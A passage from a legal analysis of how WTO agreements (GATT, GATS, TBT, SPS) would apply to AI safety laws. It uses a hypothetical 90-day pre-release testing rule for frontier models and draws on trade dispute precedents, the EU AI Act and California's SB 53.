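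A complainant might propose an alternative to the example law in which developers release models immediately while the evaluator tests them. That would fail for the same reason, since the public would be exposed to untested models in the meantime. A proposal to accept equally strict testing by a foreign evaluator would be much harder to reject, because it would provide the same protection without a second wait.

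**Application.** Panels are least deferential about how officials apply a law. They can compare two countries' waiting times, for example, without judging how dangerous AI is. Even a necessary measure loses the protection of the general exceptions if a government applies it in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or that disguises a trade restriction.

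The table adds the SPS agreement, which covers food safety and animal and plant health and has the strictest rules on evidence. The GATT and GATS columns describe the general exceptions.

| What the complainant disputes | GATT | GATS | TBT | SPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Must be on a closed list | Must be on a closed list | Any legitimate aim | Only food, animal and plant risks |
| Level of protection | Government's choice | Government's choice | Government's choice | Government's choice, without arbitrary differences |
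| Factual premise | Respected minority view can suffice | Serious threat, for public-order claims | Available scientific and technical information | Risk assessment |
| Choice of means | Necessity test for life and health | Necessity test for life and public order | No more restrictive than necessary | No significantly less restrictive alternative |
| Application | No arbitrary discrimination | No arbitrary discrimination | No less favourable treatment | No arbitrary discrimination |

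### Who has to prove what

Article 11 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding requires panels to make "an objective assessment" of the facts and the law. In *EC – Hormones* (1998), the Appellate Body said that a panel should neither redo the government's investigation from scratch nor simply accept the government's conclusions. The panel may consult its own experts, and it decides how much weight to give each piece of evidence.

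Appeals offer little chance to reopen those decisions. In *EC – Asbestos*, the Appellate Body said that it would interfere only if a panel had exceeded the bounds of its discretion, though USTR complained in 2020 that it had in practice exceeded its own authority by reviewing panels' findings of fact, including findings about what national laws mean. A government that wants to contest evidence about AI risk should therefore put its full case to the panel.

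The complainant has to prove the breach and the defending government has to prove any exception, so the burden of proof can decide a case when the evidence is thin. To show discrimination against its asbestos, Canada had to prove that asbestos and the substitute fibres were "like" products. The Appellate Body treated the cancer risk as part of that comparison and held that Canada had not proved its case, partly because it offered no evidence about consumers' preferences. France's premise that asbestos causes cancer therefore helped it before it needed any exception. One of the judges would have found the products unlike on the cancer evidence alone.

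A complainant against the example law could face the same obstacle. To argue that the law treats domestic models just below the threshold better than foreign models just above it, the complainant must show that the two groups are alike. The regulating government would reply that the larger models have dangerous abilities that the smaller ones lack. The government would have to justify the law under an exception only if the complainant overcame that reply. Under the TBT Agreement's ban on unnecessary restrictions, the complainant also bears the burden of proof on necessity.

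### The beef and asbestos cases

Food-safety law makes it easier to attack a premise, because it generally requires a government to base its measure on a risk assessment. In *EC – Hormones*, the United States and Canada challenged a European ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The EU had studies showing that hormones can cause cancer, but they did not examine residues in meat from treated cattle. One expert estimated that such meat might cause one case of breast cancer per million women. The Appellate Body gave his estimate little weight because he had not researched that specific question, and it ruled against the ban.

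The EU later commissioned new assessments and kept the ban, permanently for one hormone and provisionally for five others. The United States and Canada kept their retaliatory tariffs, which the EU then challenged. In *US – Continued Suspension* (2008), the Appellate Body found that the panel should not have tried to decide which scientists were right. A panel should instead ask whether the government's scientific basis, which may be a minority view, comes from a respected and qualified source and meets the standards of the scientific community, whether the reasoning is objective and coherent, and whether the results sufficiently support the measure.

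The Appellate Body also faulted the panel for consulting two experts who had helped prepare the international assessments the EU was disputing. A panel on AI would struggle to avoid that problem, because many of the people who know most about frontier models have worked for a developer, a government evaluator or an organisation that campaigns on AI risk.

The SPS Agreement does not cover AI models, so a safety law would more likely come under GATT, GATS or the TBT Agreement. The GATT rule on evidence is looser than the SPS rule. In *EC – Asbestos*, the Appellate Body held that a government may rely in good faith on a "divergent" opinion from qualified and respected sources, and that a panel need not decide by the preponderance of the evidence. France did not need a formal risk assessment of the kind missing in the hormones case.

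AI regulators should not rely on that passage too heavily. All four of the panel's experts agreed that asbestos was dangerous, and international bodies had recognised since 1977 that it causes cancer, so France was not relying on a minority opinion. The Appellate Body stated the rule about divergent opinions without having to decide whether such an opinion could support a ban alone. A panel facing a deeply disputed AI risk might borrow the tests from *US – Continued Suspension* to decide which minority views deserve respect.

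### Testing the premise of the example law

A panel assessing the premise that models above the threshold can cause catastrophic harm would want evidence of what such models can do, such as controlled tests of whether they help novices plan a biological attack or can break into well-defended computer systems. Reports of actual incidents would also help. Opinion surveys would carry less weight. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The survey is good evidence that qualified people take the danger seriously, but it does not show how the harm would come about, and a panel could discount it as the Appellate Body discounted the estimate about breast cancer.

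The government needs separate evidence for the threshold. Suppose the evaluator has tested ten models above 10^26 operations and twenty just below, and found dangerous abilities in six of the larger models and eight of the smaller ones. The larger models are more likely to be dangerous (60% against 40%), but the law would have delayed four harmless models and let eight dangerous ones go on sale untested. If some of those eight were domestic, the complainant could accept everything the government said about catastrophic risk and still argue that the law discriminates.

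The government could answer that a computation threshold is easy to check and that developers know before training whether they will cross it. It needs to explain why it chose this threshold and why a better one was not practical, but the threshold does not have to be perfect.

The government would also have to show that testing reduces the danger. The law's main clause lifts the ban once the evaluator has tested a model, whatever the result. Unless another clause lets the state block a model that fails, the 90 days might produce a worrying report without protecting anyone. A complainant would be wise to attack this point first, because it is weaker than the claim that AI can be dangerous.

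When experts disagree about the danger, a panel applying *EC – Asbestos* would ask whether those on the government's side are qualified and respected, not how many there are. The government would probably meet that standard for some catastrophic risks. Its position is weaker if it relies on human extinction, since Druzin and colleagues themselves class this as a threat whose existence scientists dispute. Disagreement may also help the government defend its choice of means. If experts cannot say whether a 30-day test would find the same dangers as a 90-day one, a panel may doubt that the shorter test offers equal protection, just as the Appellate Body doubted controlled use of asbestos.

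### How much a panel should defer

The best argument for deference is that wrongly condemning a safety law can do far more harm than wrongly upholding one. If a panel wrongly upholds a law, developers lose sales, but if it wrongly condemns one and the government complies, people may die in a disaster that the law would have prevented. A panel usually consists of three trade specialists, who report years after the government acted and do not answer to the public that bears the risk. Governments also cannot wait for conclusive evidence of a catastrophe, because it may not exist until the catastrophe happens.

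The case for scrutiny starts from the same lack of evidence. Nobody can disprove a disaster that has not happened, so a government that wanted to keep out foreign models could always cite the risk of one. The foreign developers have no vote in the country that excludes them. Scrutiny places little burden on an honest government, which should already have test results and reasons that it can show to a panel. Showing them is harder when the results are secret or explain how to build a weapon, and GATT lets a government withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests.

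The argument about unequal mistakes supports deference most strongly on how much risk to accept and whether a credible danger exists. It is much weaker on whether a particular threshold or waiting period reduces the danger, because a panel can ask for evidence of that without taking a side on the future of AI. Deferring to a government that sets different waiting times for different countries' models would not make anyone safer.

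### Precaution and a duty to regulate AI

Druzin and colleagues would strengthen the government's position by turning its right to regulate into a duty. They argue that experts disagree on how likely AI is to cause human extinction but generally accept that the risk is not zero. International law addresses such uncertainty through the precautionary principle. Under the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Druzin and colleagues argue that the principle has spread to public health and become a general principle of international law. They combine it with the human right to life, which obliges states to protect people as well as not to kill them, and conclude that states must regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

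Their strongest support comes from environmental law. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that states sponsoring seabed mining must take precautions where there are plausible signs of risk, even if the scientific evidence is insufficient. The tribunal took a similar approach to greenhouse gases in 2024. The extension to AI is their own, and they acknowledge that the exact meaning of the principle remains unclear.

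They also describe a more modest reading, on which precaution permits a state to regulate but doesn't require it to. This reading would be more useful in a trade dispute, and they suggest it could help shield AI safety measures from challenge. They cite the passages on divergent opinions in *EC – Hormones* and *EC – Asbestos* as support. But those passages already protect a government that doesn't invoke precaution, so it is unclear how much the principle adds.

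WTO panels and the Appellate Body have been reluctant to rely on the precautionary principle. In *EC – Hormones*, the Appellate Body said that the principle had not yet been authoritatively formulated outside environmental law, and that it did not by itself excuse panels from interpreting the treaty in the normal way. In 2006, a panel on genetically modified crops noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general principle. GATT has no general exception for measures that human-rights law requires, so even an accepted duty to regulate would affect a case mainly through how a panel interpreted the existing exceptions.

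The precautionary principle would not clearly shift the burden of proof either. Druzin and colleagues consider it logical for developers to have to prove their models safe, since developers know the most about them. They concede that this reading lacks sufficient international support and cite a 2010 judgment in which the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof on precautionary grounds. A legislature can still require developers to prove safety under its own law, but if that requirement were challenged before a panel, the government would have to justify it like any other.

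Critics of precaution object that it gives up the known benefits of AI to avoid speculative harms. Druzin and colleagues reply by citing the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle, who makes an exception for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. Even then, Sunstein wants regulators to choose the least costly effective means, which is close to the necessity test. This approach would support testing frontier models before sale, but it would count against a 90-day test if a 30-day test found the same dangers.

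## Challenging a safety rule as a technical barrier to trade

A government that challenges an AI safety law under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) can dispute the law's premise, but it must prove the premise wrong. Four governments argued that Australia's tobacco rules did not work and failed to prove it. The agreement covers only rules about products, and a frontier model that customers use over a network may not count as a product. Any forecast for AI has to be based on the agreement's text and on disputes over seal products, cigarettes and biofuel.

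### Whether the agreement covers AI models

A technical regulation lays down "product characteristics or their related processes and production methods". The WTO Appellate Body has derived three requirements from this definition: the document must apply to an identifiable product or group of products, it must lay down at least one of their characteristics, and compliance must be mandatory. The characteristic can be negative. France's asbestos ban qualified because it required products not to contain asbestos fibres.

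The TBT Agreement leaves services to GATS, so it probably does not cover remote access to a model. Whether it covers downloaded models is unsettled. *Legal Challenges and Implications of the EU AI Act* (Ko, 2026) cites a 1997 dispute over magazines in which the Appellate Body held that GATT and GATS can both apply to one measure. A panel might therefore apply the TBT Agreement to the AI inside a medical device and GATS to the online service that comes with it. Ko, an official at South Korea's trade ministry writing in a personal capacity, warns that if governments have to notify only the part of a law that concerns goods, their trading partners cannot judge the law's full effect in advance.

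Many AI safety rules also concern how a developer trains a model or runs its business, and it is unclear how many of these count as "related" production methods. The leading case is *EC – Seal Products* (2014). The EU had banned products made from seals, with exceptions including one for seals hunted by Inuit communities, and Canada and Norway complained. The panel treated the ban and its exceptions as a technical regulation. The Appellate Body reversed that finding because the right to sell depended on who had hunted the seal and why, which are not characteristics of the product. It said a related production method needs a "sufficient nexus" to the product's characteristics. But the parties had barely argued whether the hunting conditions met that standard, so the Appellate Body left the question open.

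The EU still lost part of the case under GATT. The Appellate Body accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public morals but found that the EU had applied the exception for indigenous hunts unfairly. So a government may have to defend its law under GATT even if the TBT Agreement doesn't cover it.

Frontier AI laws usually mix rules about the model with rules about the company. Training computation strongly affects what a model can do, so a rule about it probably has the necessary connection to the product, as does a rule about training data. A duty to report incidents or protect whistleblowers, however, leaves the model unchanged. A duty to secure the weights against theft is harder to classify, because it affects who can use the model without changing the model itself.

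A 2024 panel took a broader view of product characteristics in Malaysia's palm oil case. It held that being "renewable" was a characteristic of a biofuel under EU energy rules, although that status depended partly on the effects of growing the crop. A complainant could argue by analogy that being "high-risk" is a characteristic of an AI system. Later panels do not have to follow the panel's reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with the seal ruling.

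Ko considers the EU's AI Act a technical regulation. This view is persuasive for the rules on high-risk systems, which must keep automatic logs, allow human oversight and be suitably accurate. The duties on providers of general-purpose models fit the definition of a technical regulation less easily, because many of them concern documents and internal procedures. California's SB 53 fits even less well, since it mainly requires companies to publish their safety practices and report incidents.

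The EU notified the Act to the WTO as a technical regulation, but that is weak evidence that the agreement covers it. *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?* (Lachmann, 2025) reports that China once told the committee it had notified a regulation only "to show good will".

The example law might fall outside the agreement because it doesn't require a model to have or lack any particular characteristic. Developers can sell the model after the test whatever the result. The test might not count as conformity assessment either, since there is no requirement for the model to meet.

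If the legislature added a pass mark, under which any model that substantially helps novices build a biological weapon would fail, the law would specify a characteristic that models must not have, as France's asbestos ban did for products. The change would answer the objection that the test protects nobody, but it would also make the TBT Agreement much more likely to apply.

### Discrimination and the menthol exemption

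Article 2.1 forbids technical regulations that treat imported products less favourably than like products from home or from another country. The agreement has no list of general exceptions, so the Appellate Body interpreted Article 2.1 itself to leave room for public policy. A complainant must show that the products are alike and that the rule puts the imports at a competitive disadvantage. The rule still complies with Article 2.1 if that disadvantage stems exclusively from a "legitimate regulatory distinction", and a distinction is legitimate only if the government draws it even-handedly.

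The Appellate Body developed this test in *US – Clove Cigarettes* (2012). In 2009 the US Congress banned cigarettes with flavours such as clove and fruit, which attract young smokers, but exempted menthol. Most of the clove cigarettes sold in the US came from Indonesia, while American companies made nearly all the menthol ones. The United States argued that a menthol ban would burden the health system with smokers in withdrawal and create a black market. The Appellate Body was not convinced because those smokers were addicted to nicotine and could still get it from ordinary cigarettes. Menthol also masks the harshness of tobacco, as clove does, so the exemption was not even-handed.

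The panel rejected Indonesia's other claim, that the ban was unnecessary, so Indonesia won without disproving the law's premise that flavours attract young smokers. The premise helped Indonesia, because if it is true, it is hard to explain why the most popular flavour should stay on sale. Even so, the ban on clove cigarettes remained after the two governments settled in 2014.

In a case against the example law, domestic models just below 10^26 operations would correspond to menthol cigarettes. The regulating government would have a stronger defence than the United States had, because its threshold applies to everyone and it named no favoured product. But it would still have to explain why the risk changes enough at that threshold to justify a 90-day wait above it and none below.

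A long dispute over "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna suggests how the government could strengthen its case. The Appellate Body asked whether the US labelling rules were calibrated to the risks that different fishing methods posed to dolphins in different waters. The United States lost several rounds, revised the rules and won in 2018. An AI regulator could similarly calibrate its rule to risk by requiring a shorter test for models somewhat below the threshold, or by testing any model that performs as well as those above it.

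### Whether the law restricts trade more than necessary

Article 2.2 prohibits technical regulations that restrict trade more than necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective. The listed objectives include national security, the prevention of deceptive practices, and the protection of human health or safety. The list is open, so the EU could also invoke fundamental rights. The necessity test resembles the one under GATT, but it explicitly includes how serious the consequences would be if the objective were not met. The complainant usually proposes alternatives, which must contribute as much to the objective but may do so in a different way.

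A panel judging the risks considers "available scientific and technical information", among other things. Druzin and colleagues would apply the asbestos ruling on minority opinions to AI. That ruling concerned a GATT exception that the defending government had to prove. Under Article 2.2 the complainant has the burden of proof, so scientific uncertainty should help the regulator at least as much as it did under the GATT exception.

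A rule justified by national security is still subject to the agreement. In a committee discussion that Lachmann describes, India argued that its measures fell outside the agreement because they served national security. The United States replied that Article 2.2 lists national security as a legitimate objective. On the US reading, an AI law defended under this article on security grounds still has to pass the necessity test. The security exception in GATT raises separate questions.

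### Australia's evidence on cigarette packs

*Australia – Tobacco Plain Packaging* shows how a panel judges whether a measure works when the evidence is disputed. Since December 2012, Australia has required companies to sell cigarettes in drab brown packs without logos, with the brand name in a standard typeface. Honduras, the Dominican Republic, Cuba and Indonesia complained. Their main argument under Article 2.2 was that plain packs did not reduce smoking, which they could argue without denying that smoking is harmful.

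The complainants attacked the studies behind the law. Many of these measured how people felt about a pack, or whether they said it would make them quit, but not what they then did. The complainants' experts also analysed sales and smoking rates after 2012 and reported that the packs had made no difference. Australia's experts criticised their models and presented analyses that found an effect.

The panel reported in June 2018. It first considered whether research supported the idea that plain packs make smoking less appealing and health warnings more noticeable. It then examined how attitudes, attempts to quit, smoking rates and sales had changed since the law took effect. Australia had also raised tobacco taxes and enlarged its health warnings, which made the effect of the packs hard to isolate, but the panel did not require Australia to do so precisely. Smoking had fallen, some statistical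 evidence suggested that the packs had contributed, and further effects might take years to appear. The complainants had not shown that the packs could not contribute.

The panel also rejected the alternatives the complainants had proposed, which were a minimum age of 21 for buying tobacco, higher taxes, better information campaigns and official approval of each pack design. It found that plain packaging restricted trade by reducing tobacco sales. A tax that reduced smoking just as much would probably reduce imports just as much, so it was not clearly less restrictive. The Appellate Body, which had heard the appeal before it lost its quorum, upheld the result in June 2020. It criticised the panel for relying on two statistical points that the parties had not had a chance to discuss, but found the other evidence sufficient.

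Proving that an AI safety test does not work would be harder still. Honduras and the other complainants had several years of sales figures, but a test meant to prevent a rare catastrophe may leave no comparable data, because the catastrophe might not have happened even without the test. A complainant would do better to study the tests themselves, for example by checking whether evaluators missed abilities that outside researchers later found.

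It could also ask when the evaluator finds dangerous abilities. Suppose past tests uncovered ten, nine of them within the first 30 days and the last on day 80. A 30-day test would have missed one, so it would not offer the same protection. The complainant might instead propose that sales begin after 30 days while testing continues, with a duty to withdraw the model if the evaluator finds a problem. The public would then have been exposed to the tenth ability for 50 days. That might be tolerable for a model that the developer can switch off, but nobody can reliably withdraw a file that users have already downloaded. The proposal is therefore weaker for downloadable models, which are also more likely than hosted ones to count as products under the TBT Agreement.

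Two other provisions would support a challenge to the law's design. Article 2.8 requires governments to regulate performance rather than design "wherever appropriate". The computation threshold is more vulnerable here than the pass mark because it describes how a developer made a model rather than what the model can do. The government could again reply that computation is easy to check. Article 2.3 requires a government to drop a regulation if changed circumstances allow a less restrictive one. If better tools cut the time for a thorough test from 90 days to 20, a law that still required 90 days could become unlawful.

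The AI Act's bans could also be challenged under Article 2.2. *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (Soprana, 2024) examines the banned systems and finds potential conflict with both agreements. The banned systems include those that infer people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A complainant could argue that the EU already accepts some uses of the technology and could permit more under strict conditions. The EU could answer that conditions would not stop employers from pressuring staff to consent. A potential conflict falls well short of a breach, and the complainants in the tobacco case could not prove that milder measures would work as well.

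### International standards

Article 2.4 requires governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the objective. In the 2002 dispute over sardines, the Appellate Body held that the complainant has to prove that the standard would work. Under Article 2.5, a panel presumes that a regulation is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade if it pursues one of the listed objectives and accords with a relevant international standard. The complainant can rebut that presumption.

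The agreement doesn't name the bodies whose standards count, but a qualifying body must be open to all WTO members. For AI, the obvious candidate is a joint committee of two standards organisations, ISO and IEC. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024) reports that the committee had published 31 standards by August 2024 and was developing 36 more. A year later it had published 37 and was working on 47 more. But its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should manage AI and doesn't set a limit on dangerous abilities, so a government could hardly qualify for the presumption for a 10^26 threshold by citing it. Australia tried to qualify by citing World Health Organization guidelines on tobacco, but the panel refused to treat them as an international standard for plain packaging.

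Ko expects trouble over standards in the EU. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system is presumed to comply if it follows European "harmonised" standards, which must respect EU values and fundamental rights. If the EU decides an international standard protects those rights too weakly, it could impose its own specifications. A trading partner could then argue that the EU had ignored a relevant international standard, and the EU would reply that the standard was inappropriate for its aims. Countries can agree on a safe voltage more easily than on how much bias or surveillance to tolerate, so Ko doubts international standards will settle such questions soon.

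### Conformity assessment

Article 5 governs conformity assessment, the procedures for checking that a product complies with a rule. A procedure must not be stricter than necessary to give the importing country "adequate confidence" that the product complies, taking account of the risks if it does not. A test of an AI model for catastrophic abilities can therefore be stricter than a safety test for toys. Because this duty concerns only the checking, a complainant could accept the ban on models that help to build weapons and still object that the evaluator takes too long to test a model.

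Other duties apply to the way officials carry out the procedure.

| Provision | What the government must do | Possible objection to the 90-day test |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.1 | Give like products equal access to assessment in comparable situations | The evaluator accepts applications only from companies with a local office |
| 5.2.1 | Work as fast as possible and take foreign products in no less favourable an order | Domestic models move ahead in the queue |
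| 5.2.2 | Publish the normal processing time or tell applicants what to expect | Developers cannot plan a release date |
| 5.2.3 | Request only the information it needs | The evaluator demands the weights when remote access would do |
| 5.2.4 | Protect confidential information about foreign products as well as it does for domestic ones | Foreign developers' secrets get weaker protection |
| 6.1 | Accept equally reliable foreign results whenever possible | The evaluator repeats a test already done abroad |

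Ko applies these rules to high-risk systems under the AI Act. Conventional product testing assumes that a product stays the same after sale, but an AI system may change through updates or further learning. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", unless the provider planned the change and the first assessment covered it. Ko argues that if the EU demanded a new assessment after every small update, it might exceed what adequate confidence requires, but if it ignored important updates, the first certificate would mean little.

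Ko raises similar doubts about the Act's requirements for data and access. Training data must be complete and free of errors "to the best extent possible", which is hard to check in a vast collection of text and images. In some cases an assessor may also examine the trained model and its parameters. Ko argues that such access could endanger trade secrets and might not explain the system's decisions.

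These conflicts are possible, but several depend on how strictly the EU applies the rules. Ko notes that the Act lets most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own compliance. He also treats a supplier's own declaration as a milder alternative to outside testing, so the EU has already adopted the kind of measure a complainant would usually propose. His argument is stronger for biometric systems, some of which need an outside assessment. Ko concludes that the underlying problem is that the agreement was written for physical goods that do not change, and he calls for new rules.

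### Notification and time to adapt

Under Article 2.9, a government must notify a draft technical regulation if it may significantly affect trade and does not follow a relevant international standard. It must do this early enough to consider other members' comments. Article 5.6 imposes a similar duty for conformity assessment. After publishing the final regulation, the government must normally give exporters at least six months to adapt. It can shorten these steps in an emergency, and it can shorten the six months if waiting would defeat the regulation's purpose. In the clove cigarette case, the United States also lost because it had not notified the ban properly and put it into effect after only three months.

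The EU notified the AI Act in November 2021, but the notified draft was the Commission's original proposal, which had no chapter on general-purpose models. Legislators added those rules before the Act was adopted in 2024. A government that objects to them could ask whether the EU gave its trading partners a proper chance to comment on the part of the Act that matters most to frontier developers.

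Notification duties can also apply to American state laws. The TBT Agreement requires central governments to notify technical regulations from the level of government directly below them, so the federal government might have to notify an act such as New York's if it counted as a technical regulation.

### Raising a concern in the committee

A government that objects to a notified draft usually sends comments first. If it isn't satisfied with the reply, it can raise a "specific trade concern" in the TBT Committee. Other members can support the concern, and the regulating government normally answers. The minutes record what each side said.

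WTO members had raised 886 trade concerns about technical barriers by late 2025, according to Lachmann. Only 57 disputes had involved the TBT Agreement, and 11 of those had led to findings under it. Members had also raised a trade concern about the measure in all 11 cases, though in one case only after the dispute had begun.

Lachmann built a database of 47 concerns raised in the TBT Committee up to summer 2025 about the intangible side of digital products, such as software, cybersecurity and AI. Of these, 25 dated from 2020 or later. Nineteen were about Chinese measures, 16 about EU measures and three about US measures. The United States raised 25 concerns, China 21, the EU 18 and Japan 17, some of them jointly. China raised 14 of the 16 concerns about EU measures. None of the 47 had become a formal dispute.

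The best-documented concern about an AI law is China's objection to the AI Act, first raised in March 2022. Among its eight initial points, China called the definition of an AI system too broad, asked the EU to drop regulators' access to source code, and argued that error-free training data was unrealistic for machine learning. It later questioned the conformity assessment procedures and the size of the fines. The EU replied that its definition drew on one from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and had to cover future technology. It said that authorities could see source code only if they made a reasoned request and needed the code to assess a high-risk system. It added that the fines followed the model of EU data-protection law.

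China eventually stopped asking for a new definition, but the one in the final Act remained broad. Sekine notes that legislators did soften the data requirement, adding "to the best extent possible" to a rule that had originally demanded error-free and complete data. It is unclear whether China brought about this change, because others had also criticized the original wording as too heavy a burden on developers. Lachmann doubts that the exchange was much of a dialogue, since the EU mostly explained its proposal and showed little sign of taking suggestions. He finds that such concerns lead at most to minor technical changes, and that the regulator's internal politics matter far more.

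Discussions of Chinese cybersecurity rules have been even less productive. Between 2017 and November 2025, members raised concerns about China's Cybersecurity Law 26 times and its Encryption Law 27 times, often by referring to their earlier statements. The absence of disputes therefore does not mean that the committee resolved these disagreements. Lachmann suggests that governments may avoid bringing disputes because an opponent could appeal to the vacant Appellate Body, or because they want to keep similar policies of their own.

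Even a repetitive concern can help a future complainant. Under Article 2.5, a government that prepares or applies a technical regulation with a significant effect on trade must explain its justification if another member asks. If the government told the committee in 2027 that its evaluator needed 90 days to find biological risks, then told a panel in 2029 that the time was for cybersecurity tests, the complainant could use the first answer to challenge the second.

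## Challenging a safety rule under services commitments

Most people use frontier models over a network, so GATS, the WTO agreement on services, may matter more in an AI dispute than the rules on products. A government that has promised to keep a sector open can breach GATS even with a rule that treats every company alike. It can then defend the rule under the general exceptions, and a panel will examine the rule's premise. In the leading case, *US – Gambling* (2005), the United States showed that its ban on remote gambling was necessary to protect public morals and public order, but lost because another American law appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races. Applying that ruling to AI is again an inference.

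### What governments have promised

GATS distinguishes four ways of supplying a service. In cross-border supply, the supplier and the customer both stay at home, as when someone in Paris sends questions to a model on a server in Oregon. In consumption abroad, the customer travels. A supplier can also set up a business in the customer's country, which GATS calls commercial presence, or send staff there. The example law forbids developers to offer an untested model remotely, so it mainly restricts cross-border supply. But a developer that sells access through a local subsidiary has a commercial presence, and the government may have made different commitments on commercial presence than on cross-border supply.

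A member's schedule states its limits on market access and national treatment separately for each way of supplying a service. An entry of "none" means the member has promised to impose no limits, while "unbound" means it has promised nothing. In the EU schedule that the WTO circulated in 2019, for example, the market-access entry for remote accounting services is "none" for most member states but "unbound" for seven, including France and Italy.

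Most schedules follow a list of services from 1991, which has more than 150 subsectors and no entry for AI. The nearest heading is "computer and related services", which includes data processing, databases and software implementation. A general chatbot fits there reasonably well. But if a hospital uses the same model to read scans, the importing government could argue that the developer is supplying a medical service, for which it may have promised much less. The WTO Appellate Body held in *US – Gambling* that a service can belong to only one sector of a schedule, so the choice of sector could decide a case.

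The age of the list is unlikely to protect a government. In a 2009 dispute over audiovisual products, China argued that its promise on distributing sound recordings covered only physical products such as CDs. The Appellate Body disagreed, partly because such general terms can come to cover new things. In a similar dispute over gambling, the United States argued that its commitment on "other recreational services (except sporting)" excluded betting because "sporting" included it. The Appellate Body used the 1991 list and the negotiators' guidelines to interpret the entry, and found that the United States had opened its gambling market, apparently without meaning to.

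The United States and the EU have both made broad commitments on computer services. The US commitments cover every computer services heading in the 1991 list except airline reservation systems, and they set no limits on cross-border supply. The EU's commitments vary by member state. According to Kanth (2026), China says they cover both market access and national treatment for data processing, databases, software and maintenance, apart from reservations by a few countries such as Malta and Poland.

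In later negotiations, which never concluded, both offered to define the sector more clearly. The *US Revised Services Offer* would have adopted the whole computer-services division of the United Nations classification. The European Communities, as the EU was then known at the WTO, attached a proposed "understanding" of what that division covers, and the EU has since put a version of it into several trade agreements. The understanding separates computer services from other services that computers make possible, so online banking is still classified as banking. By that logic, using a model to diagnose patients might count as a medical service, while general access to the same model would remain a computer service.

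### When the national government answers for a state law

GATS applies to measures by regional and local governments as well as national ones. According to the WTO's *Guidelines for the Scheduling of Specific Commitments*, an entry that does not cover a member's whole territory should say which parts it covers. The United States did this for foreign lawyers in its 1994 schedule, which records that New York requires them to have an office in the state and that Texas requires residency. A later offer from USTR defines the "United States" as covering all 50 states. Since the entry for computer services has no exception for California, the federal government would be responsible for SB 53 if that law violated the commitment.

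California would not be a party to the case. If the United States lost, it would have to take the reasonable measures available to it to make the state comply. If those failed, the complaining country could seek to retaliate against the United States as a whole. Under the 1994 US law that implemented the WTO agreements, only the federal government can ask a court to strike down a state law for conflicting with them, so a foreign developer could not use a WTO ruling to challenge SB 53 in an American court.

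The complainant must also identify the state law precisely. In *US – Gambling*, the panel found that laws in Louisiana, Massachusetts, South Dakota and Utah broke GATS. The Appellate Body reversed those findings because, as the campaign network Our World Is Not for Sale noted, Antigua had not made a specific enough case against the state laws. The Appellate Body also found that Antigua could not challenge a "total prohibition" on remote gambling separately from the laws that created it. A complaint about American AI regulation in general would fail for the same reason. If the complaint named sections of SB 53, it could go ahead, but it would be weak on the merits because the law mostly requires disclosure and keeps nobody out of the market.

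### Whether a safety test is a quota

Where a member has promised market access, GATS Article XVI forbids six kinds of limit unless the member has listed them in its schedule. Most are numerical, such as a cap on the number of suppliers or the total quantity of a service. The United States argued that its gambling laws set no quota because they contained no numbers. The WTO Appellate Body held that a complete ban amounts to a quota of zero, noting that the negotiators' guidelines described a nationality requirement as "equivalent to zero quota". It also upheld the panel's finding that banning a single means of delivery, such as the internet, also counts as a zero quota.

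The ruling means that a ban can break GATS even if it applies equally to domestic suppliers. Irwin and Weiler (2008) point out in *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services* that goods are treated differently. A similar internal rule on goods would come under GATT's national-treatment article, which requires the complainant to show that imports get worse treatment. Regan (2007) argues in *A Gambling Paradox* that a ban that applies regardless of nationality is not a quota. Our World Is Not for Sale worried that a country that had fully opened its waste services could not ban the dumping of toxic waste without breaching GATS.

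These criticisms are persuasive, because a quota normally divides up a market and a general ban leaves no market to divide. But a panel would probably follow the Appellate Body. The EU AI Act's outright bans, such as the one on most systems that infer employees' emotions, are the rules most open to challenge under the ruling.

The example law is a harder case. A complainant would argue it sets a quota of zero on each new model for 90 days. The regulating government would answer that any developer can sell a model once the evaluator has tested it, and can keep selling its older models in the meantime. The Appellate Body declined to draw a general line between quantity limits and quality requirements. The government probably has the better argument as long as the wait is short and predictable.

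The defending government's position is worse if the evaluator is understaffed. Suppose the evaluator can test only one model at a time and each test takes 90 days, so it can finish four a year. If ten developers apply, at least six will have to wait until the next year, and the law will work much like an annual cap of four new models. The complainant could then use the evaluator's figures to show a limit on quantity.

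### National treatment and domestic regulation

If a government has promised national treatment, even a neutrally worded rule can break that promise by shifting competition in favour of domestic suppliers. In a challenge to the example law, the complainant would again compare the foreign models in the queue with the domestic models just below the threshold.

In one respect, this claim is easier to make under GATS than under the TBT Agreement. In a 2016 dispute between Panama and Argentina, the Appellate Body held that a panel should look at the effect on competition and consider the government's reasons only under the exceptions. A government therefore could not defend the threshold at this stage as a "legitimate regulatory distinction". The danger of larger models could affect whether the two groups are alike only if it changed how they competed, for example because business customers avoided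 the larger models.

Article VI, on domestic regulation, requires a government to administer its general rules reasonably, objectively and impartially in the sectors it has opened. A developer's government would cite this duty if regulators handled a rival's later application before the developer's.

The same article restricts licensing requirements and technical standards. Sekine suggests that the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as human oversight, could count as technical standards, because negotiators have used that term for rules on a service's characteristics or the way it is supplied. The complainant would have to show that such a rule undermined a promise in the schedule and was, for example, more burdensome than necessary to ensure the quality of the service. It would also have to show that nobody could reasonably have expected the rule when the government made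 the promise. If the promise dates from 1994, the complainant could easily show this for a required test of whether a chatbot can help build a biological weapon.

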